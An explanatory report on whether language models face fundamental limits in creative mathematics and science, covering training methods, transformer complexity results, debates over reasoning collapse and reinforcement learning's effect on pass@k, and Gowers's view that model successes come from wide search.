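# Are the limits of language models in creative mathematics and science fundamental?

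## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that generate text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Since the summer of 2025, mathematicians have used them to settle problems that had been open for decades. Some mathematicians and scientists still think the models lack something that a skilled researcher has. They disagree about what is missing and whether more engineering could supply it.

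In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He asks whether AI, which can plainly solve open problems and do so faster than people, can also come up with new problems, conjectures and fields. Some of his colleagues think it never will, but he calls himself "more neutral".

### How the question arose

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist he was interviewing why models that had memorised nearly everything people have written hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said a moderately intelligent person with that much in their head would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the question in *Dwarkesh's Question* (Marginal Revolution, February 2025). Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries and nobody had asked them, but by 2025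 he was less sure.

That same month, the question reached LessWrong, a forum where much of the amateur and semi-professional forecasting of AI takes place. Cole Wyeth had written there that language models had produced "precisely zero" new insights in any area of science. Abram Demski, in *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* (2025), asked readers for counterexamples and offered one he had heard second-hand, about a chemist whose synthesis kept failing until a model suggested a modified setup that worked. The chemist could not find the idea online. Demski also cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model combined these scattered numbers and could then identify the city as Paris. Demski admitted that the setup was artificial because the experimenters already knew the answer.

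Readers suggested better candidates, and other readers criticized them. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system built around a language model, had found a record-sized "cap set" (a collection of points, no three of them in a line) in eight dimensions, but only after generating millions of short programs, a few of which worked. Google's "AI co-scientist" had proposed five hypotheses, one of which a research team had already confirmed but not yet published. Somebody then discovered that the team had published a related finding and given it to the system. One commenter pointed out that if people credit every joint discovery to the human until the model can do the whole job alone, the model's progress will look like a sudden jump.

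Wyeth's standard was proving an open conjecture that nobody had constructed for the purpose. In May 2026 a model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, so the literal claim of zero no longer holds. But Wyeth also described the standard as "conceptual knowledge production", and people still argue about whether the result meets that description.

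### How developers train and run the models

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The architecture is the fixed pattern of calculation in which the weights sit; nearly all current models use one called the transformer, which dates from 2017. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, chopped into words and word-pieces called tokens, and adjust the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. In symbols, they lower

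$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where θ stands for the weights and x_t for the token at position t. It sounds like a recipe for autocomplete, and it is. But the last line of a proof is much easier to predict for a system that has captured how the proof works, and so the exercise instils some mathematics along the way. Developers then freeze the weights. Whatever a user types afterwards changes the text in front of the model and leaves the weights alone.

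The second stage matters more for research. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check decides which ones succeeded, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely in future. The check may compare a number with the known answer. It may also be a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

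$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The rewards r are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. If all eight fail, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Much of the dispute over whether this training can take a model beyond its starting abilities begins with this case.

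During these attempts, the model mostly writes chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before its answer and that it can read back as it continues. It can work through a special case, run into a contradiction and try something else. Attempts in which the model catches its own errors succeed more often, so the training reinforces them, and a model trained this way benefits far more from a long chain of thought than its predecessor did.

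A chain of thought can't grow forever, because a model can only take into account a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. To keep a model working on one problem for hours, developers use a scaffold, which is software that runs the model repeatedly, gives it tools and stores its notes. When the window fills, the scaffold saves a summary and starts a new run from it. Yang-Hui He describes arrangements in which one agent writes a proof, a second checks it and a third checks the second agent's review.

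Before scaffolds were good at this, people did it by hand. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether an algorithm that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983, a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, always settles at that point. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives Ryu's account. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each one, kept the sound parts and pasted them into a new prompt. After about twelve hours of this over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and after a few more days he had a proof for the original algorithm. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he said. If Lean does the checking and a program does the pasting, the loop can run overnight.

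### Three explanations for a shortfall

When a language model fails at some part of research, the cause may be any of three kinds of limit, so the usual division into fundamental and superficial is too coarse. An affordance gap is a shortfall that disappears when the same trained model gets tools, memory, time or a way to act. A training gap is one that more or different training would remove without changing the kind of model. An architectural limit is one that no tool and no amount of training would remove in this kind of model.

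The first two can be tested directly. If adding a tool fixes the failure while the weights stay fixed, it was an affordance gap. Yang-Hui He gives the example of finding the seventh decimal digit of 23/145. A chatbot from three years ago would guess and be right one time in ten, while a current system passes the division to a program that can do arithmetic. If no tool helps but training the same architecture differently does, it was a training gap. Testing in this order can mislead, though, because a failed first test may only mean that the model needs training before it can use the tool. Extra time, for example, does little for a model that has never learned to use it.

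No experiment of this sort can establish an architectural limit. Even if ten tools and ten training recipes all fail, an eleventh might work. Repeated failure makes a limit more plausible, but showing one requires an argument that covers every possible training run. Silvère Gangloff attempts something close to this in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026). He argues that current systems recombine and search over building blocks of a kind that somebody has fixed in advance. FunSearch, for example, looks for a large set because its operators told it to look for sets. If that describes the models correctly, then inventing a new kind of object is "out of reach in principle, not just slower". The conclusion follows from the premise, but Gangloff says that he infers the premise from the pattern of results so far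 and hasn't proved it, so a result that breaks the pattern could undermine it.

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern answered Patel's question by arguing that models don't learn after training and don't think unless prompted. This diagnosis falls almost entirely into the first two categories. The lack of learning comes from a choice developers make, since they could keep updating the weights during use. To get models to think unprompted, Gwern proposes a loop that repeatedly draws pairs of concepts from a store, prompts a model to look for a link between them, and has a critic discard dull links. If Gwern is right that this would work, the lack of unprompted thinking is an affordance gap. A LessWrong post introducing the essay argued that because models had already produced some insights, the problem had to be practical rather than fundamental. That doesn't follow, because a system might be capable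 of one kind of insight and incapable of another.

Clean tests are also rare in practice. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort AI theorem-proving methods into training strategies, search while answering, and workflows of cooperating agents, and stress that the three overlap. When a company announces a result from a new model inside a new scaffold, outsiders can't tell whether the model or the scaffold closed the gap.

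### Kinds of creativity

Models might manage some kinds of insight and not others, so we need names for the kinds. The usual names come from the philosopher Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and distinguishes three ways of arriving at either. In *Three Types of Creativity*, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy gives a mathematical example of each of the three.

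Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. For example, Grigori Perelman used the mathematics of flow to prove the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted set of rules to find out what they allow. Starting from four axioms, mathematicians spent 150 years compiling the full list of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Du Sautoy suggests the square root of minus one as an example. Sixteenth-century mathematicians were sure that no square is negative, and some of them made new mathematics possible by dropping that assumption. Du Sautoy wonders whether a computer given only data that rules out such a number would ever propose it.

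In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) considered combination the hardest kind of creativity for machines. A computer can pair ideas endlessly, but picking out the interesting pairs takes a vast store of knowledge about the world, which no program had at the time. Training on most of the world's text has since changed that, and today's sceptics, including Gangloff, tend to accept that the models can combine ideas but deny that they can achieve transformation. Boden thought changing the rules was relatively easy for a program, since it can alter them at random. The hard part, especially in art, was stating what makes one altered version better than another.

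The border between exploring and transforming is also not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something the old rules forbade, and Boden accepts that somebody has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. Two mathematicians can therefore agree on exactly what a model did and still disagree about whether it was transformational.

### Reading a claim about what AI can do

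Claims about ability need as much care as claims about creativity. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a template for them: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some level of human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, with some success rate and at some level of correctness and quality. Two people who seem to disagree about whether AI can do mathematics have often just filled in the "some"s differently.

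Tao's example of a claim with most of its blanks filled is the second batch of First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions the contributors knew and had never posted online. The organisers ran four AI systems, using models available to the public on 28 May 2026, and experts refereed the answers. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. (At least one, from any of four systems. The success rate of a single system could be a good deal lower.)

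Most evidence is not like this. Tao warns that people announce successes but not failures, and that the announcements often omit the number of attempts, the computing cost, the human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. He told Quanta Magazine that the successes were scattered in "a big sea of unreported failures". A few projects do report the total number of problems alongside the successes. Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, on 67 problems. It improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the remaining eight. The research organisation Epoch AI collected 49 open problems, and Yang-Hui He counts ten of them solved by the autumn of 2026, five by AI alone.

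Reporting bias weakens some conclusions more than others. A correct proof is still correct however many failed attempts came before it, so one well-documented success refutes the claim that models can never do something, though it is little evidence of how often they can. If the announcement leaves out a mathematician who supplied the key idea, the success doesn't refute that claim either. This is a good reason to want the records Jiang and colleagues ask for, which cover human interventions as well as tools and computing costs.

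The list below gives the landmarks from July 2025 to October 2026. Quanta Magazine reported those up to February 2026, and Yang-Hui He reported those from May to October 2026.

- July 2025: gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- October 2025: Nesterov's convergence problem
- November 2025: AlphaEvolve's 67 problems
- January 2026: hypercubes in Bruhat intervals
- February 2026: First Proof, first batch
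- May 2026: the unit distance conjecture
- July 2026: the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions
- August 2026: a non-sofic group; a complex structure on the six-sphere
- September 2026: Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean; the Navier–Stokes problem
- October 2026: OpenAI's 722 papers on 372 open problems; the classification of finite simple groups in Lean

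## Whether the architecture or the training sets a ceiling

The landmarks of 2025 and 2026 show how far language models have come, but there could still be a ceiling above that level. Some sceptics attribute one to the transformer architecture, which does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. Others attribute it to reinforcement learning, which they argue only makes a model more likely to write what it could already have written.

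### What a transformer can compute

A transformer produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, so a hard question gets as many layers per token as an easy one. Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row, and someone reads out a long list of swaps and then asks where cup 3 ended up. A person follows the cups swap by swap. A transformer that has to answer as soon as the list ends has the same number of layers for ten thousand swaps as for ten, so a long enough list requires more steps than its layers can carry out.

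Complexity theorists, who sort problems by the resources it takes to solve them, have made this precise. One of their smaller classes is TC⁰, which holds the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer answering at once can't solve anything outside TC⁰. Following the cups is outside it, and so is working out whether a network of one-way streets leads from one address to another. (Both statements assume that certain classes differ, which nearly everyone believes and nobody has proved.)

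Chain of thought changes the picture, because the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and then read it back. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. If n is the length of the input and t(n) the number of intermediate tokens, then

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many intermediate tokens. On the left, whatever a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) does in t steps, some transformer can do by writing t tokens first. On the right, a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, give or take logarithmic factors.

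The length of the chain therefore determines which problems the model can solve. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length hardly helps. One about as long as the input is enough for the cups problem, and one that grows with the square of the input's length is enough for the one-way streets problem. If the chain may grow as any polynomial in that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, the usual theoretical stand-in for everything a computer can feasibly do.

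The proof builds a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, with each new token recording one step of the machine. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer has to find the last token at which the machine wrote there. This is hard because a transformer tends to hold positions as averages with different denominators. Merrill and Sabharwal turn each number into a vector of length one so that the denominators cancel. Two of these vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 if the numbers are equal and less otherwise, so attention can pick out the match.

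The construction needs idealised attention, a slight change to how the network rescales its numbers, and arithmetic whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. Other constructions need less. According to the related-work survey in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that a transformer of constant depth and finite precision can use chain of thought to solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need ever more layers.

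The theorem gives neither side much evidence about research, because it doesn't separate mathematicians from transformers that can write out intermediate steps. Checking a formal proof line by line takes time polynomial in its length, so a transformer can do it with a long enough chain of thought. Finding a proof of a given length is probably outside P, but that would be an obstacle for any computer, and there is no good reason to think human brains escape it.

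The theorem doesn't give optimists much support either. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. It also doesn't account for the amount of computation required. A chain that grows with the square of the input would need 100 million tokens for an input of 10,000, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably intractable in practice. And the theorem is about problems with a definite answer, whereas much of research is deciding what to ask.

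Transformers have a proven limit, or one proven assuming some standard conjectures, but it applies to a transformer that has to answer immediately. Letting the same model write before it answers removes the limit, so this is an affordance gap.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Whether trained models actually use their chain of thought to carry out long procedures is a question for experiment. In June 2025 a group at Apple reported that they don't, at least beyond a certain size of problem. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules:

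- Tower of Hanoi: move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
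- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a target arrangement.

A simulator checked every move. The group compared models trained to reason at length with versions that answer more directly, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the direct versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions were more accurate. As the puzzles grew larger still, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks.

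As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought until near the collapse, then wrote shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle that needs only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suspected this was because the web has fewer worked examples of River Crossing. They concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises, and that current approaches may face fundamental barriers.

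The best-known reply appeared within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) attributed the models' failures to the experiment. Writing out a Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out at twelve or thirteen disks, and the solutions for larger cases could not fit. Worse, the Apple group had scored models as failing River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which has no solution. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the Hanoi solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for proper statistics.

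The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from the revised version of their paper, along with the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. The objection about length doesn't explain the remaining failures. Lawsen conceded that most models failed before nine disks, well short of the token limit, and suggested that they were cutting their answers short. But the revised paper reports that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40. Saving space could explain why a model stopped there, but not why it made an illegal move.

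Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on code by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where a teacher who sets an integral to be done by hand already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. They add that the standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This does weaken Lawsen's test, since a model can recall a famous ten-line program without reasoning about disks at all. In research, though, everyone can use code, and nobody would judge a mathematician by whether they could list 255 moves without a mistake.

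Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to settle the matter by rerunning two of the puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models. To keep output length from limiting the model, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from where the last had ended. The model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, because they avoided illegal moves but often moved the disks back and forth without end. The model did much better on River Crossing. When tested only on solvable cases, it reliably ferried 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

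If a model can handle 100 pairs but not eight disks, "collapse of reasoning" looks like the wrong description. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another. In a long repetitive task, a model must keep picking the few relevant tokens out of many that look alike. It does so slightly inaccurately, the inaccuracies add up, and when they cross a threshold a wrong token comes out. From this they derive a formula for accuracy that depends on the length c of the task and on two fitted numbers, a noise rate r and a count q of the directions in which errors can plausibly go. For q = 2 it reduces to

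$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}.$$

When r = 0.0001, the formula gives an accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. Accuracy drops this steeply even though the noise rate is constant and no specific failure occurs. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belongs to the same architecture family, so developers can change the length at which accuracy drops.

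All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, which are old by this field's standards. They showed that those models were unreliable at executing long procedures without running code, even when given the procedure. The length objection doesn't explain away this weakness. But running a short program removes it, and the systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026 could often do that.

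### Measuring what a model can do at all

The argument from training needs a way to tell a model that can't solve a problem from one that rarely does. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will probably seem unable to solve it if tested once, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts.

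Researchers average this over a set of problems, and which of two models has the higher average can depend on k. For example, a model might solve problem A with probability 0.3 and problem B with probability 0.01. Suppose training raises A to 0.9 and, as a side effect, lowers B to zero. The average pass@1 rises from about 16% to 45%, but the average pass@256 drops from 96% to 50%, because before training 256 attempts would nearly always have solved both problems. The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but worse for someone who can generate 256 answers and has a way to spot the right one.

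### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that this happens in practice. They compared base models (models that have been through only the first stage of training) of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained versions scored higher with one answer per problem, but as the number of answers grew, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 answers per problem. The pattern was the same for coding and visual problems, where the starting models had already had some further training.

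The longer the training went on, the wider the gap became. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on competition-style problems it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each version could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for school students, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. A model that gets hundreds of tries at a numerical answer may guess it by luck, so the researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound derivation for most of these problems. They concluded that the training makes the model better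 at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ways of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the share of problems solved at every number of tries.

Chance alone makes some such narrowing likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "optimisation dead zone" for the problems on which every attempt fails. A model most needs to learn from these problems, but they give it no training signal.

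Liu and colleagues replied in 2025 with ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that prolonged training widens the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. If so, Yue and colleagues simply stopped training too early. Their own results suggest otherwise, because more training made their models worse, but ProRL used a different training recipe and a different starting model.

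Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined the measurements and found problems on both sides. Researchers had been identifying crossovers by looking at graphs, but the estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so error bars drawn separately at each k can't show whether two curves really cross. Yang instead estimated the gap between the curves and required good evidence of both a lead at small k and a deficit at large k. Of nine public models tested at the usual token limits, only one met this standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests. The original case for narrowing had used four of the nine as evidence.

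The results depended heavily on the token limit, because base models produce rambling answers and a cut-off answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31% of its attempts, and its trained version did in 12%. No crossover appeared at that limit, but a clear one appeared on the same problems at 32,000 tokens.

Yang then ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems, with the higher limit and 128 attempts at each. ProRL beat its base by 11 percentage points at k = 1 but trailed it by 2 points at k = 128. The base overtook it somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. Another model of the same size, DeepScaleR, showed the same pattern, but two models with 7 billion weights showed no reliable deficit at any k up to 128. Narrowing happens to some models under some recipes, and the effect is small compared with the gain at k = 1.

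Yang found that training improved ProRL's results on hard problems on average, contrary to the usual account that training helps with problems the base model finds fairly easy and hurts on the hard ones. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts, but after training it solved one 105 times and the other never. The trained model's deficit at large k came from the 2 or 3% of problems on which it had settled on one wrong answer and gave it repeatedly. Even when Yang supplied up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the model usually failed to finish it correctly.

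This is a serious defect for research, where the obvious approach is often wrong, but it is fairly specific and researchers have started to work on it. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that training usually makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, p is probably near 1/8, which already puts pass@256 so close to 1 that further training on that problem can't raise it. Nearly all the later updates therefore make the model more reliable on problems it can already solve, without extending the range of problems it can solve. In their run on a 7-billion-weight model, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training set raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% on two hard benchmarks, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

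Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in ordinary training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. Some of these gains may be luck, because a model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 about three times in four. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained only on problems with no observed success. Their check scores a failure as −1, so a training rule that uses this score directly can still push the model away from what it has tried. After this training, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

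Cai and colleagues escaped the dead zone more directly. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of what it could solve, chose 20 problems near that limit, trained the model briefly on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then went back to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the base, while ordinary reinforcement learning had left it half a point below. A sceptic can fairly say that the new ideas came from the stronger model, but a few dozen worked solutions still moved a limit that had been attributed to the model being trained.

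Short training runs do mostly sharpen what a model can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. Longer training added what the paper calls a modest genuine gain in reasoning. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* gives a theorem on which both camps can be right. The base and trained models' curves must cross if training makes the model worse at the hardest problems the base model can occasionally solve, but they need not cross otherwise.

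The claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base model can do has not held up as a general law. Common training recipes tend to show this limit, but changing the recipe weakens or reverses the tendency, so this report classes it as a training gap.

### OMEGA and the three kinds of generalisation

Pass@k counts solved problems but doesn't distinguish the kinds of steps they required. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) describes a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI that is meant to distinguish them, modeled on Margaret Boden's three types of creativity. Forty templates generate problems in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested them on problems that differed from the training set in a controlled way.

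The tests of exploratory generalisation used harder versions of the training problems, such as a twelve-sided figure after training on eight-sided ones. Training raised accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points on familiar problems and 19 points on moderately harder ones, but training on difficulty levels one to four did little for level five. The accuracy of four leading models of the time, tested without extra training, also fell steeply as the problems got harder. In about 38% of its wrong responses, DeepSeek-R1 had reached the right answer in its chain of thought before moving on to a wrong one, so these errors came more from failing to check answers than from failing to find them.

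Compositional generalisation meant combining two skills the models had practised separately, such as computing a greatest common divisor and then using it to find the roots of a polynomial. The models did well on each skill alone but poorly on the combination.

Transformative generalisation requires the model to find a new method when the familiar one stops working. One training problem in *OMEGA* (2025) is to count the different five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Listing the possible mixes of letters and adding up the arrangements of each gives the answer, 130. The matching test problems need a cleverer way of counting that more or less works backwards. Accuracy on transformative tests was typically near zero, even after training.

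Dziri concluded that reinforcement learning mainly reinforces patterns the model already has, but later results count against OMEGA's finding on composition. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary problems chained together. Accuracy on chains of three, which the models hadn't practised, rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for the combinations. OMEGA trained the skills separately, which would explain why its models failed to combine them.

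Researchers disagree about how much help a model needs to start combining skills, though in each account below it depends on having the right training examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen some two-part examples. Without them it gained nothing, although it had every skill required. The paper notes a tension with work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The results in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) are closer to Yuan's, since models that had properly learned the separate skills went on to combine them under reinforcement learning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a game in which players do arithmetic on given numbers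 to reach a target. They found generalisation that pass@k doesn't reveal, and also cases where generalisation fails.

The transformative result is harder to dismiss but also harder to interpret. It relies entirely on a trick mathematicians already know, so it tests whether a model will drop one known method for another, which is much less than Boden meant by changing the rules. A model that fails even this test looks unpromising. But the models given extra training were small, and they were rewarded for the ordinary method on all 1,000 of their training problems, so it would be surprising if that training had taught them to abandon it.

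### What the results of 2026 leave standing

The sharpening argument places a trained model's ceiling at the level of its base model, but it doesn't establish how high that level is. When a model found the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, either its training had added something or the base model already gave some probability to an argument nobody had ever written down. That result makes it very hard to maintain both that reinforcement learning only sharpens and that the models can't produce anything new.

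Whether a base model was "already able" to solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. If its chance of success on each attempt is 1 in 100, it needs 69 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem, and if the chance is 1 in a billion, it needs about 700 million. Training that raises the chance from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 has in practice given the model a new ability, even if the base model could, strictly speaking, already produce the solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a proof, but they reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts. That is true of the competition problems they tested, though nobody has shown it for open problems. The experiments in this dispute mostly used models with at most 32 billion weights, partly because outsiders can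 seldom get both the base and trained versions of a leading model.

The dead zone is the part of the argument that is still persuasive. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on, and a model may never succeed on an open problem. It also has no solution to copy, since nobody has solved the problem. Training on easier problems may raise the odds on harder ones until an attempt succeeds, and results from 2026 suggest that this works more often than sceptics expected. How often it fails is unknown, since developers seldom announce failures.

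## Finding solutions by wide search

A model that rarely solves a problem can still solve it by trying often enough, as the arithmetic of pass@k shows. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, thinks this explains much of what language models had achieved in mathematics by August 2026. In his blog post *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) suggested that models do well because they know a great deal of mathematics and can make a great many failed attempts. People can make far fewer, so good mathematicians learn to abandon unpromising approaches early.

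### Why so many counterexamples

A few days after OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved ten open problems, Gowers wrote that nearly all the most famous problems models had solved came down to finding an example or a counterexample, such as an arrangement of points, a polynomial map or a group. The logical form of a statement doesn't tell you whether proving it means finding an example, so Gowers rejects the conclusion that models are especially good at existential statements, which assert that something exists.

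He compares two results. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that in every dimension n there are two spaces, X and Y, whose ways of measuring length differ about as much as they possibly could. In symbols,

$$\exists N\ \forall \text{ odd } n \ge N\ \exists \text{ primes } p_1, p_2, p_3:\ p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = n,$$

$$\exists c > 0\ \forall n\ \exists X, Y \text{ of dimension } n:\ d(X, Y) \ge cn,$$

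where d(X, Y) measures how much one has to distort X to turn it into Y. The two statements have the same shape, yet mathematicians call the first a theorem and the second an example. Vinogradov's difficulty was getting three primes to add up to a given n. Gluskin had no trouble giving his spaces the right dimension, and all the work lay in finding two that were far enough apart. (He chose them at random and showed that this nearly always works.)

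Proving a theorem also involves searching for something that meets certain conditions. Someone attempting a proof by induction may need to find a stronger statement that makes the induction work, and someone trying to show that property P implies property Q may look for a third property that follows from P and implies Q. Skill at proving existential statements would therefore help models with other theorems just as much.

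Gowers starts instead from two undisputed strengths of language models, wide knowledge and speed. These suit problems best solved by trying many ideas, none of them especially novel, until one works. He finds some support in how experts react to the models' solutions. They are often amazed at first, but on a closer look decide that the approach wasn't all that new and that a suitable expert could have found it with the right small hint. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because finding that hint may have been most of the problem.

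He then lists eight ways to look for an example and thinks four of them suit a fast, well-read machine:

- run through a stock of standard examples
- pick an object at random
- show that a typical object works
- build the object piece by piece, when each requirement is easy to meet on its own

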